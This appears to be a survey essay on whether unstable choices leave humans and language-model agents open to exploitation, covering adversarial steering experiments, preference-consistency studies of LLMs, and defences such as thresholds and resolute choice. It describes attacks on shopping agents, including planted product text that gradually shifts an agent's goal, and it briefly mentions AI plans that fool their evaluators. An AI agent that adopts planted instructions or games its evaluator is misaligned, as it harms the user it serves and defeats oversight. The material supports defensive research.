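| Choosing between two squares | Which squares would pay on each trial, with exactly 25 rewards for each square overall | 484 | 157 | People chose the adversary's target 70% of the time, against 50% for someone with no preference |
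| Pressing a key for "go" signals and holding back for "no-go" signals | The order of 350 signals, 90% of them "go" | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors per person, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Investing money with a partner | How much the partner repaid in each of 10 rounds | 232 | 209 with a profit-seeking adversary, 155 with one that sought equal earnings | The profit-seeking adversary earned more than a partner who repaid at random; the other produced a smaller gap in earnings |

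In the first task, people saw a smiley face when their choice was rewarded. The adversary had to decide whether each square would carry a reward before the person chose, and it could not just withhold rewards from one square. Simulations against the fitted network suggest that it placed the target's rewards on trials where the person would probably choose the target, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to notice them. If someone tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try of the other square, the adversary seems to have put a reward on the other square just after they left it.

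The adversary's success depended heavily on whether it was trained for the way its victim learns. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value, and it steered that algorithm to the target 73.4% of the time. It succeeded only 58.1% of the time against the network fitted to people, and the adversary trained for people succeeded only 55.2% of the time against Q-learning. The adversary trained for people also did somewhat worse on real people than on the network, where it had reached 76.4%.

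People may have lost nothing by choosing the target so often. Each smiley face was worth 1 cent, and anyone who stayed with one square throughout would have collected 25, whatever the adversary did. Someone who switched at the right moments could have collected more. The experiment therefore shows that an adversary can steer people towards a target, but not that it can lead them into a dominated sequence of choices.

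In the go/no-go task, the adversary fixed the order of the signals in advance and never saw a person's responses. It put more of the "no-go" signals near the end, when people were more prone to press the key by mistake, but spread them out enough that people did not become alert to them. This came closest to changing only the presentation, since the number of each kind of signal stayed the same. The 2.2 extra errors are less than 1% of the 350 signals. They did not reduce anyone's pay, because participants received a flat fee. The figures exclude anyone who made 32 or more errors.

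In the investment game, a person received 20 units per round and could send some of them to a partner, played by the adversary. The experimenters tripled whatever the person sent, and the adversary could return all, some or none of the tripled sum. The profit-seeking adversary repaid generously at first, which encouraged larger investments, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It gave up money early to gain more later, whereas an adversary that maximised its profit in each round separately would never have repaid anything.

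An investor who sent nothing would have kept 200 units. Finishing with fewer does not mean that an investor followed a dominated sequence, because the same investments would have been profitable with a generous partner. Like the adversary in the task with two squares, the adversary in this game changed what people actually received, so it resembles an untrustworthy business partner more than someone who rewords an offer.

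In *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 reanalysis, George, Iyer and colleagues looked for the part of the decision process that the steering affects. They fitted networks with only four units and examined where each one settles if the same event keeps happening, such as an unrewarded choice of one square. In the task with two squares, the adversary significantly changed only the response to unrewarded choices. For one of the squares, the settling point moved from −0.24 to 1.11, which on a log-odds scale corresponds to a probability rising from about 44% to 75%. In the go/no-go task, the responses to both kinds of signal changed.

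This fits the tactics in the simulations, where the adversary hid one square's rewards and kept people choosing the other through long stretches without any reward. But the finding comes from networks fitted to behaviour, and a different network might divide up the same behaviour differently. George and colleagues also report that a person's starting point predicts how susceptible they are, with a correlation of −0.60 and a slope of −0.86. If they measured susceptibility as the change from that starting point, the slope would be near −1 even if people's end points were unrelated to their starting points. They propose using their method to audit systems that control rewards for signs of covert steering, which would require it to predict susceptibility in new people.

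### Altered images shown to people

Changes to appearance alone can also affect people's judgements, at least when they have almost no time to look. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for about 63 to 71 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. They designed the alterations to fool ten image-recognition networks at once, after adding to each a layer that imitates the blurring in the human eye. The changes were visible on the screen, but generally did not alter what people saw when they had unlimited time to look.

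Elsayed and colleagues checked whether people made more errors simply because the alteration degraded the picture. They also showed photographs to which they had added the same alteration upside down. The inverted alteration degrades the picture about as much but no longer matches its contents. People made more errors when the alteration was the right way up. The difference was very clear for cats and dogs and for vegetables, and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

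A further test used photographs that matched neither label. For example, people had to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog after the experimenters altered the picture to make the networks more likely to classify it as a dog. In all three groups of images, people chose the label favoured by the alteration at a rate above chance. This is good evidence that the alteration pushes people towards a particular answer and doesn't just confuse them.

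*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, a later study, reports that such changes affect machines far more than people. Neither study used a planned sequence, and participants lost nothing by choosing a wrong label. The experiments by Dezfouli and colleagues used planned sequences but mostly changed the payoffs, so these studies do not show that an adversary could repeatedly exploit people by altering appearances alone.

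### Gradual drift in a shopping agent

A language model that shops for a user reads many pages before it buys, so an adversary has several chances to influence one purchase, and an attack on a single listing uses only one of them. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks whose influence builds up over a long interaction. In its example, a user tells the agent to favour cheaper products, and the adversary plants text in product descriptions and search results that gradually promotes another aim, such as buying a certain brand. One language model plans the attack, another writes the text and revises it in response to the agent's behaviour, and a third judges whether the agent's objective has changed.

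The attack made the agent adopt the adversary's objective in 92.2% of cases with Qwen-3, 73.7% with GPT-5.1, 15.8% with Gemini 3 Flash and 5.3% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. An agent that buys a more expensive product from the promoted brand has failed its user, but the product may also be better, so the purchase is not necessarily dominated. Some of the planted text also went beyond rewording an offer by claiming authority or redefining the task. An agent that believed this text may have been trying to follow what it thought were the user's new instructions.

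## How easily do the choices of current language-model agents flip?

The attacks in AgentLAB took many steps and used other language models. Much smaller changes can also affect what a model chooses, such as adding one sentence to a product listing or swapping the order of two products.

Experiments on how easily agents' choices flip can support conclusions of different strengths. The weakest is that a choice flipped. A stronger one is that the flip led to a worse purchase, in which the buyer paid more or got less than with another available option. The strongest is that the model completed a series of trades that left it with less than it could have kept. Most of the experiments from 2025 and 2026 show only that choices flipped, and several involve no adversary.

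### Do a model's valuations add up?

Some systems that choose on a user's behalf use a language model to turn the user's description of their tastes into dollar amounts, then choose as if a single utility function had produced those amounts. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single utility function could have produced them. Six models answered two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms: the most the user would pay for a single item, and, given two offers with their prices, how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

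A model's answers about how much the user would pay for each option should agree with its answers when it compares two offers directly. Suppose a model answers that the user would pay up to $300 for room A and $380 for room B, and the rooms cost $200 and $250. Room A would leave the user $100 better off and room B $130 better off. If someone then asks the model how much B's price could rise before the user became indifferent between the two offers, it should answer $30.

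Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times to average out random variation. They then searched for the dollar values that best fit all the average answers, allowing each item any value. The table gives the typical remaining error, in dollars and as a share of the listed prices.

| Model | Flights | Apartments (monthly rent) | Hotel rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 (4.6%) | $38 (1.6%) | $109 (19.9%) |
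| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 (2.1%) | $48 (2.0%) | $104 (18.9%) |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 (4.0%) | $52 (2.2%) | $106 (19.2%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 (3.0%) | $74 (3.2%) | $128 (23.2%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 (4.9%) | $142 (6.1%) | $198 (36.0%) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 (5.0%) | $65 (2.8%) | $247 (44.9%) |

The hotel test used only three rooms, each at three prices, so its errors are not directly comparable with those from the other tests. Each of the six models was given nine tests, and five models failed all nine. Qwen failed only four, although its errors for flights and hotels were the largest. Qwen's answers probably varied more from one call to the next, which makes inconsistency harder to prove.

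Each model favoured different offers under the two kinds of question in 1 to 6 of 48 comparisons, even after allowing for sampling error. Claude Opus 4.8 reversed most often, and GPT-5.5 and Qwen least often. The offers and the user were the same in both questions, so the form of the question caused these flips. Significant differences in amounts were far more common, occurring in 42% to 88% of comparisons.

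An agent can lose money even if it ranks its options consistently, because the dollar values it puts on the differences between them may not add up. Suppose it always ranks C above B and B above A. It values B at $10 more than A and C at $10 more than B, but in a direct comparison it values C at $50 more than A. A trader can charge it almost $50 to swap its A for C. The trader can then pay it a little over $10 to swap C for B, and the same again to swap B for A, which leaves the agent with A and almost $30 less than it started with.

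Ford and colleagues compared each model's direct answer about two offers with the sum of two answers that went through a third offer. The gap between them was significant in 6% of comparisons for Qwen and 69% for Claude Opus 4.8. In a small further test, every model's average gap was larger when the route had 8 or 16 small steps than when it had 2. A trader could take this gap each round if the model traded at its stated amounts. But the models never traded, and they answered each question without seeing the others. The study had no human participants, so it cannot show which answers were closer to what a real user would want, or whether people would have been more consistent.

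### Are the cycles just noise?

If a model's choices are partly random, some cycles will appear by chance. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests whether chance could explain the cycles found in seven open-weight models. The models compared 50 jokes, 50 American cities by population, 50 isotopes by half-life, and 50 people in moral dilemmas where a runaway car must hit one of two people. Each model saw every pair in both orders and in four wordings.

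Chawla and colleagues tested a condition that noisy but coherent choices must meet. Suppose a model has one fixed score for each item and adds independent random noise of the same kind to each score before comparing them. If it chooses A over B 70% of the time, and B over C 80% of the time, it must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. In nearly every combination of model and task, the models violated this condition by more than such noise could explain. The violations remained significant when the comparison included only answers to the same wording in the same order.

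In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several coherent rankings. Suppose it picks one of three rankings at random before each answer: A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B. A is above B in two of the three, B is above C in two, and C is above A in two. The model's most common answers to the three pairs therefore form a cycle, even though each answer comes from a coherent ranking. The same cycle arises in majority voting when three voters each hold a different one of these rankings.

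A trader could exploit such a model by offering it the three swaps in turn. The model would accept each offer two times in three, so a full cycle would take 4.5 offers on average. If the model instead kept one ranking for a whole conversation, it would refuse to complete the cycle. One-off comparisons can't show which of these a model would do.

A trader might also be able to charge larger fees to an agent that switches between rankings than to one with ordinary noise around a single ranking. Noise mostly reverses close choices, where the agent loses little by picking the worse option. An agent that switches rankings can strongly prefer one option under the first ranking and the other under the second, so it might pay a large fee for each swap.

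The effective number of rankings in the moral dilemmas was 1 for Gemma 4 31B, 2.6 for a set of human answers and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The last figure is doubtful, because the fitting method allowed at most five rankings and became less reliable at five. Several rankings usually predicted new choices at least as well as one did, but they cannot fully explain the violations, because Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking on three of the four tasks and its answers still violated the condition there. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that random errors shared between comparisons could look like several rankings.

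A model that produces several different rankings doesn't necessarily have several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its population rankings and forty-first in its main one. Population is a matter of fact, so this inconsistency presumably came from factual confusion rather than competing values.

An earlier study, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025), was more reassuring. It found that ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 generally chose transitively. Only the Chat and Instruct versions, which are tuned for conversation and for following instructions, violated transitivity.

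### Steady rankings, unsteady strength of preference

Results look much better when the options are simple and economic. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, choose between investment portfolios. Each portfolio was described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk, and the models answered with a single letter.

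When one portfolio offered both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it. Choices were also nearly always transitive, with scores from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to a perfect 1 for four of the models. Buchanan and Foster got these scores by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging away the effect of position, which a seller would have no reason to do.

Position had a large effect when the two portfolios were identical. A model with no bias would pick each letter half the time and score 1. Three models scored 0.000 because they almost always picked the same letter, and the best score was 0.836. Buchanan and Foster argue that this has no economic consequence, because the user ends up with the same portfolio either way. That seems right for identical portfolios, but a seller who put the more expensive of two nearly identical products in the favoured position might gain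 a little. The bias would probably fade as the price difference grew.

They also added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. This should not change how strongly a model favours one of the original two, but it did for every model. Scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, where 1 means no change. For a single comparison, a score of 0.122 would mean the third portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15, and a score of 0.920 would mean a change of about 17%.

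Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking stays relatively stable but the strength of its preferences does not, and that this instability shows only when the model is nearly indifferent. This is reassuring if an opponent can only rearrange the menu, but less so if the opponent also sets prices, as in the two-good pump.

### Preferences that predict choices but not effort

An agent's answers to a questionnaire may also be weak evidence of what it will do elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, choose between pairs of outcomes. The outcomes were political policies, or lives saved from different countries, religions or species. They fitted a utility function to each model's choices on each topic. These functions predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, and never fewer than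 88.9%.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. They were promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. If the fitted utilities worked as incentives, a model would write better when promised an outcome it had ranked highly. A panel of language models that had not seen the promises preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt included an appeal to work hard, the panel preferred the resulting entry 76.8% of the time, which shows that the models were able to write better.

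The models may not have believed in the sponsor, and writing well is a different activity from trading. Still, the result makes it harder to infer a model's conduct from its stated preferences. A model loses nothing from a cycle in those preferences if it doesn't act on them when it trades, and a model that answers a questionnaire coherently might still trade incoherently.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. A utility function that predicts 94% of choices still gets about 1 in 18 wrong, and a test with enough repeated questions can show that the errors are too systematic to be noise. A trader who can choose which goods to offer would concentrate on those errors. Simple portfolios differ in only two numbers, so they probably leave less room for competing considerations than moral dilemmas do. Ford and colleagues set the strictest standard because they required the dollar amounts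 to add up. Amounts can fail that test even if the ranking contains no cycles.

### Sentences and positions that sell products

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tried to influence agents' choices in a simulated online shop, running more than 80,000 trials with 17 models. Their software, ABxLab, alters a web page before the agent sees it. The agent had two product pages open and had to put one product in its cart. The experimenters added a sentence such as "This product is a best seller!" under one product's title and compared the agent's choices with those it made when neither page had an added sentence. They repeated the experiment with pairs that had equal ratings, and again after making the prices equal too.

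The table shows the change in a product's chance of being chosen, in percentage points, for some of the models.

| | Added sentence, products as listed | Added sentence, equal ratings and prices | Viewed first, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +30.7 | +62.1 | −39.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +37.2 | +55.9 | −23.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +31.2 | +55.8 | −47.4 |
| GPT-5 | +13.4 | +53.3 | −5.1 (not significant) |
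| GPT-4.1 Nano | +0.5 (not significant) | 0.0 | +92.7 |
| People | +9.9 | not tested | not tested |

On average, the 30 human participants were less sensitive to these cues than any of the models. But most of the added sentences changed more than the presentation. An expert's recommendation is information, and "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" changes the offer. The models also seem to have treated the recommendations as information, because the effect almost disappeared when the prompt mentioned that the user distrusted experts.

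The order in which an agent views two pages normally gives it no information about the products, so the large effects in the last column are flips. They don't show that the agent bought a worse product, because the ratings and prices were equal. When the products differed, an added sentence might well have led an agent to choose a more expensive or lower-rated one, but Cherep and colleagues report how often choices changed, not how much the buyer lost.

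Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured that loss. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The premium at that point is the sentence's price-equivalent. Positions were balanced, so that each product appeared first equally often. Their main subject was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which gave these results:

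| What the favoured listing claimed | Does it add information? | Headphones | Coffee machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | Very little | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Best-selling model, with over 100,000 customers | Yes | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Recommended by experts in the field | Yes | 19.8% | 21.6% |
| Only a few left | Yes | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 9 out of 10 buyers keep it, when the other listing says that 1 in 10 returns it | No | 22.3% | over 26% |
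| A percentage instead of the equivalent fraction | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the fifth row, wording alone led GPT-4o to make worse purchases. It often chose the more expensive product even though both listings stated the same return rate. The rewording was worth a price premium of 22.3% for GPT-4o, or $29 on a $130 pair of headphones. It was worth 9.3% for Claude Haiku, 7.6% for Claude Sonnet, 1.6% for GPT-4o mini and nothing for Llama 3.3 70B, so a seller cannot assume wording that works on one model will work on another. Buecheler and colleagues tested only one version of this wording, on six pairs of products in each category, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

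The price-equivalents also rank the claims differently from a count of flips. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product that was about to sell out 95% of the time, and the one that 9 in 10 buyers keep only 72% of the time. Yet scarcity was worth about a fourteenth as much money as the keep rate, because a small price increase cancelled its effect.

Position also affected the models' choices. When two products were identical and no sentence favoured either, appearing first was worth a price difference of at most 3.2% for the models that were highly sensitive to price, 14% for GPT-4o mini, and over 80% for Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B. When the prices of two identical products differed by 10%, GPT-4o mini made the dominated choice of choosing the more expensive one in 35% of trials, while the better models GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet did so in only 1%.

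GPT-4o slightly preferred the first product in this experiment, which put both products in one prompt. In ABxLab, where it opened two web pages, it strongly preferred the second. An adversary exploiting position therefore has to know how the products will be presented to the agent as well as which model it uses.

Buecheler and colleagues also tested something close to a true rewording attack. They had a language model write twelve truthful versions of one headphone description, all with the same facts and selling points. The premium GPT-4o would accept ranged from 2.3% to 8.0% across the versions. This range is much smaller than the one between different selling points, and it comes from a single pair of products. A seller can also gain by testing selling points before choosing one. The selling point that scored best out of nine on GPT-4o was worth 13.3 percentage points more than the average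 of the nine in a fresh test.

Even the format of the data can affect a model's choices. Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. A claim of 10,000 customers was worth 2.0% to it when the product details were ordinary text and 10.8% when the same details were structured data.

Sellers also control product photographs. *Visual Persuasion*, cited by Buecheler and colleagues, found that edited images steer the choices of models that accept images. Buecheler and colleagues could not put a price on such edits, because the models they tested with images picked the first option almost every time. An edit that hid a scratch on the product would be false information rather than a perturbation.

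### Bets and pumps built from a model's own answers

Rewording a question can also expose a model to a sure loss on bets. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro at a low reasoning setting. The model gave a 3% chance that direct conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027. In a separate chat, it gave a 10% chance that the death toll would "reach four figures" by then. If the model traded at those odds, a bettor could buy a ticket from it that pays $1 under the first wording for 3 cents, sell it a $1 ticket on the second wording for 10 cents, and keep 7 cents whatever happened. The model also gave a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the 2028 presidential election and someone who is not a Democrat a 55% chance, for a total of 105%.

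These examples were selected to show failures, so we can't tell from them how often the model fails. Nobody placed any bets, either here or when Andrews and Sarkar measured the arbitrage profit on stock forecasts.

The closest work to the classic money pump is Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper's *Dutch books and money pumps: Rectifying vulnerabilities in LLMs through rationality* (2025). According to Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, they found incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences in language models, and constructed sets of bets and series of trades that exploit these flaws. Andrews takes such findings as evidence that violations of rationality can be costly and that developers can reduce them. Andrews also mentions other work in which models that reasoned for longer before answering obeyed the axioms of rational choice substantially better.

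However, coherence alone would not stop an agent's choices from flipping. To protect a shopping agent from a seller who rewrites listings, the repair would also have to make the agent value each product the same under every version of its listing.

### How far each experiment went

| Work | Strongest result for exploitation |
|---|---|
| Chawla and colleagues | Cycles with the presentation held fixed, so no flip caused by a perturbation |
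| Zhou and Ackerman | None; stated preferences did not affect the quality of work |
| Ford and colleagues | Flips between two forms of question, without an adversary |
| Buchanan and Foster | Effects of position between identical options, and changes in the strength of preference |
| Cherep and colleagues | Flips caused by the order of viewing |
| Buecheler and colleagues | Worse purchases caused by wording or position alone |
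| *From Prompts to Posteriors* | Odds that would allow a sure loss, with no bets placed |
| Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper | Dutch books and money pumps constructed against models |

A model whose stated preferences form a money pump might still refuse the third swap when it can see that it is about to pay to get back what it started with. In a full demonstration, the model would accept every trade in turn, with the earlier trades in view and its balance falling, and then repeat the cycle.

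The shopping experiments could not have produced such a result, because their agents bought one product and stopped. If GPT-4o could also resell, the range of 2.3% to 8.0% across truthful rewordings gives a rough idea of how much a trader might take. A trader who sold the agent $130 headphones under the best description and bought them back under the worst might gain about $7 each round. An agent that only buys can lose that money just once per purchase, but a seller with thousands of such customers can profit without repeat purchases.

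## Can an agent avoid exploitation while its choices stay unstable?

A trader could take about $7 a round from GPT-4o by selling it headphones and buying them back, but only if the model traded whenever a deal looked even slightly favourable. An agent might therefore avoid exploitation without acquiring stable preferences, by changing when it trades, what it remembers or whom it deals with.

### Refusing small gains

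If the agent in the two-good pump accepts a swap only when the perceived gain, after the fee, exceeds a threshold k, the most it will pay for each swap falls by k. The most it can lose per cycle therefore falls from 2ε to 2(ε − k), reaching zero at k = ε. At that threshold, any swap the agent accepts is an improvement by its unperturbed values, so a coherent agent cannot return to A with less money.

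For the headphones, a threshold of about $3.70 per swap would be enough to offset the effect of the twelve truthful descriptions. But the wording about how many buyers keep the product had an effect worth $29, and a threshold that high would rule out most ordinary bargains on $130 headphones.

A threshold rules out some good trades. Suppose ε is $0.50 and honest traders offer the agent 100 swaps, with true gains spread evenly between zero and $2. An adversary offers another 10 swaps and takes almost $0.50 − k on each.

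| Threshold | Honest gains forgone | Loss to the adversary | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 20 cents | $1.00 | $3.00 | $4.00 |
| 50 cents | $6.25 | $0 | $6.25 |

Full protection costs more than exploitation here, and a 20-cent threshold costs the agent least. But the adversary may offer more swaps. If it offered 100, an agent with no threshold would lose $50, and the 50-cent threshold would cost least.

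A threshold doesn't help an agent that must choose an option, such as a program that has to book one of two hotels tonight. It also doesn't repair cyclic preferences. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 20 cents, can still lose almost 60 cents per cycle with a 50-cent threshold, because the perturbations cancel the threshold. It would need a threshold of 70 cents to prevent this.

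### Beliefs that move too little

Some agents with mistaken beliefs are also safe, depending on the direction of the mistake. *The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) models an agent and an adversary that start with the same nonzero probabilities for a finite number of possible states. The agent then sees a signal. The adversary knows how the signal works and how the agent responds to it, but not which signal the agent saw. It offers one menu of gambles, and the agent takes one or none.

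An agent underreacts to a signal if its new probabilities lie between its old ones and those given by Bayes' rule (inclusive), the standard rule for learning from evidence. It overreacts if it moves past the Bayesian answer in the same direction. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer prove that an agent that underreacts to every signal does at least as well, on average, as if it had refused every offer. If the agent overreacts to even one signal, the adversary can make the agent's average loss arbitrarily large. The proofs assume that the Bayesian answers to the signals are affinely independent, which for three signals means that the answers do not lie on one line. With only two signals, the agent is safe if and only if it underreacts to both.

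Suppose the chance of rain is 50%, and a good forecast should lower it to 30% while a bad one should raise it to 70%. The two forecasts are equally likely. An agent that overreacts lowers its estimate to 10% or raises it to 90%. The adversary offers it a ticket for 80 cents that pays $1 if it rains. The agent refuses the ticket after a good forecast but buys it after a bad one, when it is worth only 70 cents. The agent loses 5 cents on average, and the adversary can multiply that loss by selling it more tickets at once.

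An agent that underreacts might move its estimate only to 40% or 60%. After a good forecast, it would pay 39 cents for a ticket worth 30 cents. But the adversary doesn't know which forecast the agent saw, and at that price the agent also buys after a bad forecast, when the ticket is worth 70 cents. The agent loses 9 cents after a good forecast and gains 31 cents after a bad one, for an average gain of 11 cents.

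Von Beringe and Whitmeyer show that the agent remains safe from exploitation even if its reaction to evidence is random, provided that it has finitely many possible reactions and they all count as underreactions. Given the same evidence and the same price, it could buy a ticket once and refuse it another time without losing on average. This is good evidence that unstable choices need not be exploitable, but the limits on the adversary are strict.

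The protection fails if a perturbation changes the agent's starting probabilities. With two states and two signals, an agent with the wrong starting probabilities always overreacts to one of the signals, from the adversary's point of view. The protection can also fail if the adversary makes a second offer. Suppose one wording makes the agent react fully to a bad forecast and put rain at 70%, while another makes it raise the probability only to 60%. The adversary first offers a rain ticket for 69 cents under the first wording. If the agent refuses, the adversary leaves. If the agent buys, it has revealed which forecast it saw, so the adversary switches to the second wording and sells it a no-rain ticket for 39 cents. The agent has then paid $1.08 for two tickets that together pay exactly $1, even though it never overreacted.

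### Looking ahead

Foresight stops the standard money pump, which ends at the first refusal. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* describes an exploiter who repeats a refused offer at the next stage, for a fixed number of stages. An agent with cyclic preferences accepts the last offer, because nothing follows it. At the offer before that, it knows that it will accept the next one whatever it does now. Refusing would leave it one step further back in the cycle when trading ends, and it prefers the position one step further on, so it accepts. The same reasoning applies at every earlier stage, so the agent accepts every offer and pays to return to where it started.

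An agent that looks ahead can still lose money to perturbations in a single trade. Suppose the agent owns A, B is really worth 20 cents more, and ε is 50 cents. Today the adversary makes B look 30 cents worse than A and announces that tomorrow it will make B look as good as it can and offer it for 69 cents. The agent correctly predicts that B will then look 70 cents better than A and that it will buy. By today's evaluation, that purchase would leave it 99 cents worse off, so it pays the adversary 98 cents to cancel the offer. It still has A and is 98 cents poorer, the same result as going once round the two-good pump without looking ahead.

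### Sticking to a plan

The agent could have kept its 98 cents by deciding today to refuse tomorrow's offer, and then refusing it. This is called resolute choice. A resolute agent evaluates its possible plans once and follows the one it ranks highest, so the adversary can distort only that one evaluation. The agent may choose a plan that is up to ε worse than the best, but it will not pay again to reverse itself.

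Gustafsson considers six versions of resoluteness and rejects all of them as answers to money-pump arguments. An agent that follows its plan against its present preference chooses what it now considers worse. If adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, the original ones still seem irrational, so "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". A plan that makes the agent unable to deviate adds an option that the original problem didn't contain, and that option could have drawbacks that make it not worth taking. Gustafsson considers it irrational for an agent to care about keeping to its plans for its own sake, because the reasons for adopting a plan may no longer apply when it is time to act on it.

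Rabinowicz regards resoluteness as a useful ability that rationality does not require. He compares an agent at different times to a family that shares its money but lets each member spend it independently. If the members disagree, a trader can pump the family even though each member acts rationally. He also points out that a resolute agent needs an outcome worth aiming for, which some cyclic preferences may not provide.

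These objections matter less to someone who just wants a shopping program to stop losing money. A developer can make a program keep to a spending plan whether or not doing so is rational in Gustafsson's sense.

### Never taking less than you turned down

Elliott Thornley proposes a weaker rule for agents with incomplete preferences, which is never to choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. Suppose a traveller has no preference between a week by the sea (A) and a week in the mountains (B). Adding a $10 voucher to the seaside week makes it better (A+), but the traveller still has no preference between A+ and B. If the traveller were indifferent between A and B, they would prefer A+ to B.

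A traveller who starts with A+ might swap it for B, and then B for A, without acting against any preference. The traveller has then lost the voucher and gained nothing in return. Thornley's rule allows the first swap but not the second, because A is worse than A+.

If the traveller has transitive preferences, knows which offers are coming and reasons backwards, following the rule never requires them to act against a preference. A conflict would arise if the rule forbade an option for being worse than A+ and the traveller preferred that option to the only alternative. But by transitivity, the alternative would also be worse than A+, so the traveller would have foreseen that everything ahead was worse and kept A+.

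Gustafsson objects to a closely related policy, under which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to abandon it. By the time the traveller chooses between B and A, A+ is no longer available. The traveller has no preference between the two holidays left, so it is hard to see why choosing A would be irrational. But Thornley's argument is about what advanced AI agents will do, and they have good reason to follow a rule that prevents losses and has no downside for them. Another critic objects that real agents rarely know which trades they will be offered. Thornley replies that they can treat an uncertain offer as a lottery, and that a loss caused by an offer they could not foresee is no reason to change their preferences.

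The guarantee also assumes that preferences stay the same, so flips can break it. Suppose the agent gives up A and pays 69 cents for B. The adversary then makes B look bad and offers A back for 29 cents. Keeping B and buying back A now both look worse than the A it could have kept for free, so the rule forbids both. The agent needs a further rule, such as keeping what it has whenever everything is forbidden. It must then refuse a swap it currently prefers, which is the kind of resoluteness Gustafsson calls irrational. But its total loss is at most ε, or 50 cents here, however long the trading continues, because every swap it accepts must look at least as good as the A it started with, and how good a swap looks can be off by at most ε.

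### When the adversary can alter memories and forecasts

Thornley's rule works only if the agent remembers what it turned down. If the adversary can erase the record that the agent once had A for free, the pump again takes 98 cents per cycle. An adversary that can only make the agent underestimate its earlier balance by a further 10 cents each time can still take about 10 cents per cycle.

A resolute agent has to remember its plan and interpret it as intended. The plan "pay at most 20 cents for B" leaves less room for manipulation than "buy B if it is clearly better". Foresight is probably the least reliable of these defences, because an agent that pays to cancel a future offer may also pay to cancel one that would never have been made. The trading threshold is the most robust because it needs no memory of past trades and no forecast, but it fails if the adversary's budget is larger than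 the developer assumed.

Developers can reduce the risk by storing past trades and spending limits where sellers cannot change them, and by checking each purchase with ordinary code. A language model that keeps its notes in the same text as the product pages it reads lacks this protection against planted text like that used in AgentLAB.

### Averaging and choosing whom to deal with

An agent can also value each offer under several descriptions and take the average. If the adversary writes only one of ten descriptions, changing the agent's valuation under that description by 50 cents changes the average by only 5 cents. The most the agent can lose per cycle then falls from $1 to 10 cents. Averaging works especially well for order effects, since two products have only two possible orders and the agent can try both.

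Paraphrasing the input doesn't protect the agent if the adversary's influence survives rewording. Most paraphrases of "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" would still mention the buyers who keep the product and leave out those who return it. Averaging answers to the same question, repeated word for word, isn't enough either, as it helped GPT-OSS-120B only modestly.

The agent should average its valuations rather than take a majority vote among them, because majority votes can form cycles. In Rabinowicz's example, where 100 options are ranked in 100 respects, 99 respects favour each step of the cycle. Average valuations cannot form a cycle, because each option gets a single number. When averaging works, though, the agent's final choices no longer flip, so averaging is a way to build stable choices from unstable valuations.

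Restricting who may make offers, and which ones, can limit exploitation but leaves the instability in place. A program that may buy but never resell loses at most ε on each purchase. A ban on repeating refused offers would stop Rabinowicz's persistent exploiter, since an agent with foresight can already avoid the standard pump. A list of approved sellers helps if the user can tell in advance which sellers are honest, but it also excludes good deals from unlisted sellers. It doesn't help if an approved shop keeps testing its wording to see what sells.

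### Do values have to withstand inputs the agent avoids?

The AI researcher Alex Turner argues that an agent's values need not withstand adversarial inputs if the agent has no reason to look for such inputs. He criticises designs in which an AI searches for the plan that an evaluator grades highest, because that search favours plans that fool the evaluator. Turner compares a child who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard with one who wants to work hard. As they become cleverer, the first has a reason to look for tricks that raise her rating, while the second has no use for them.

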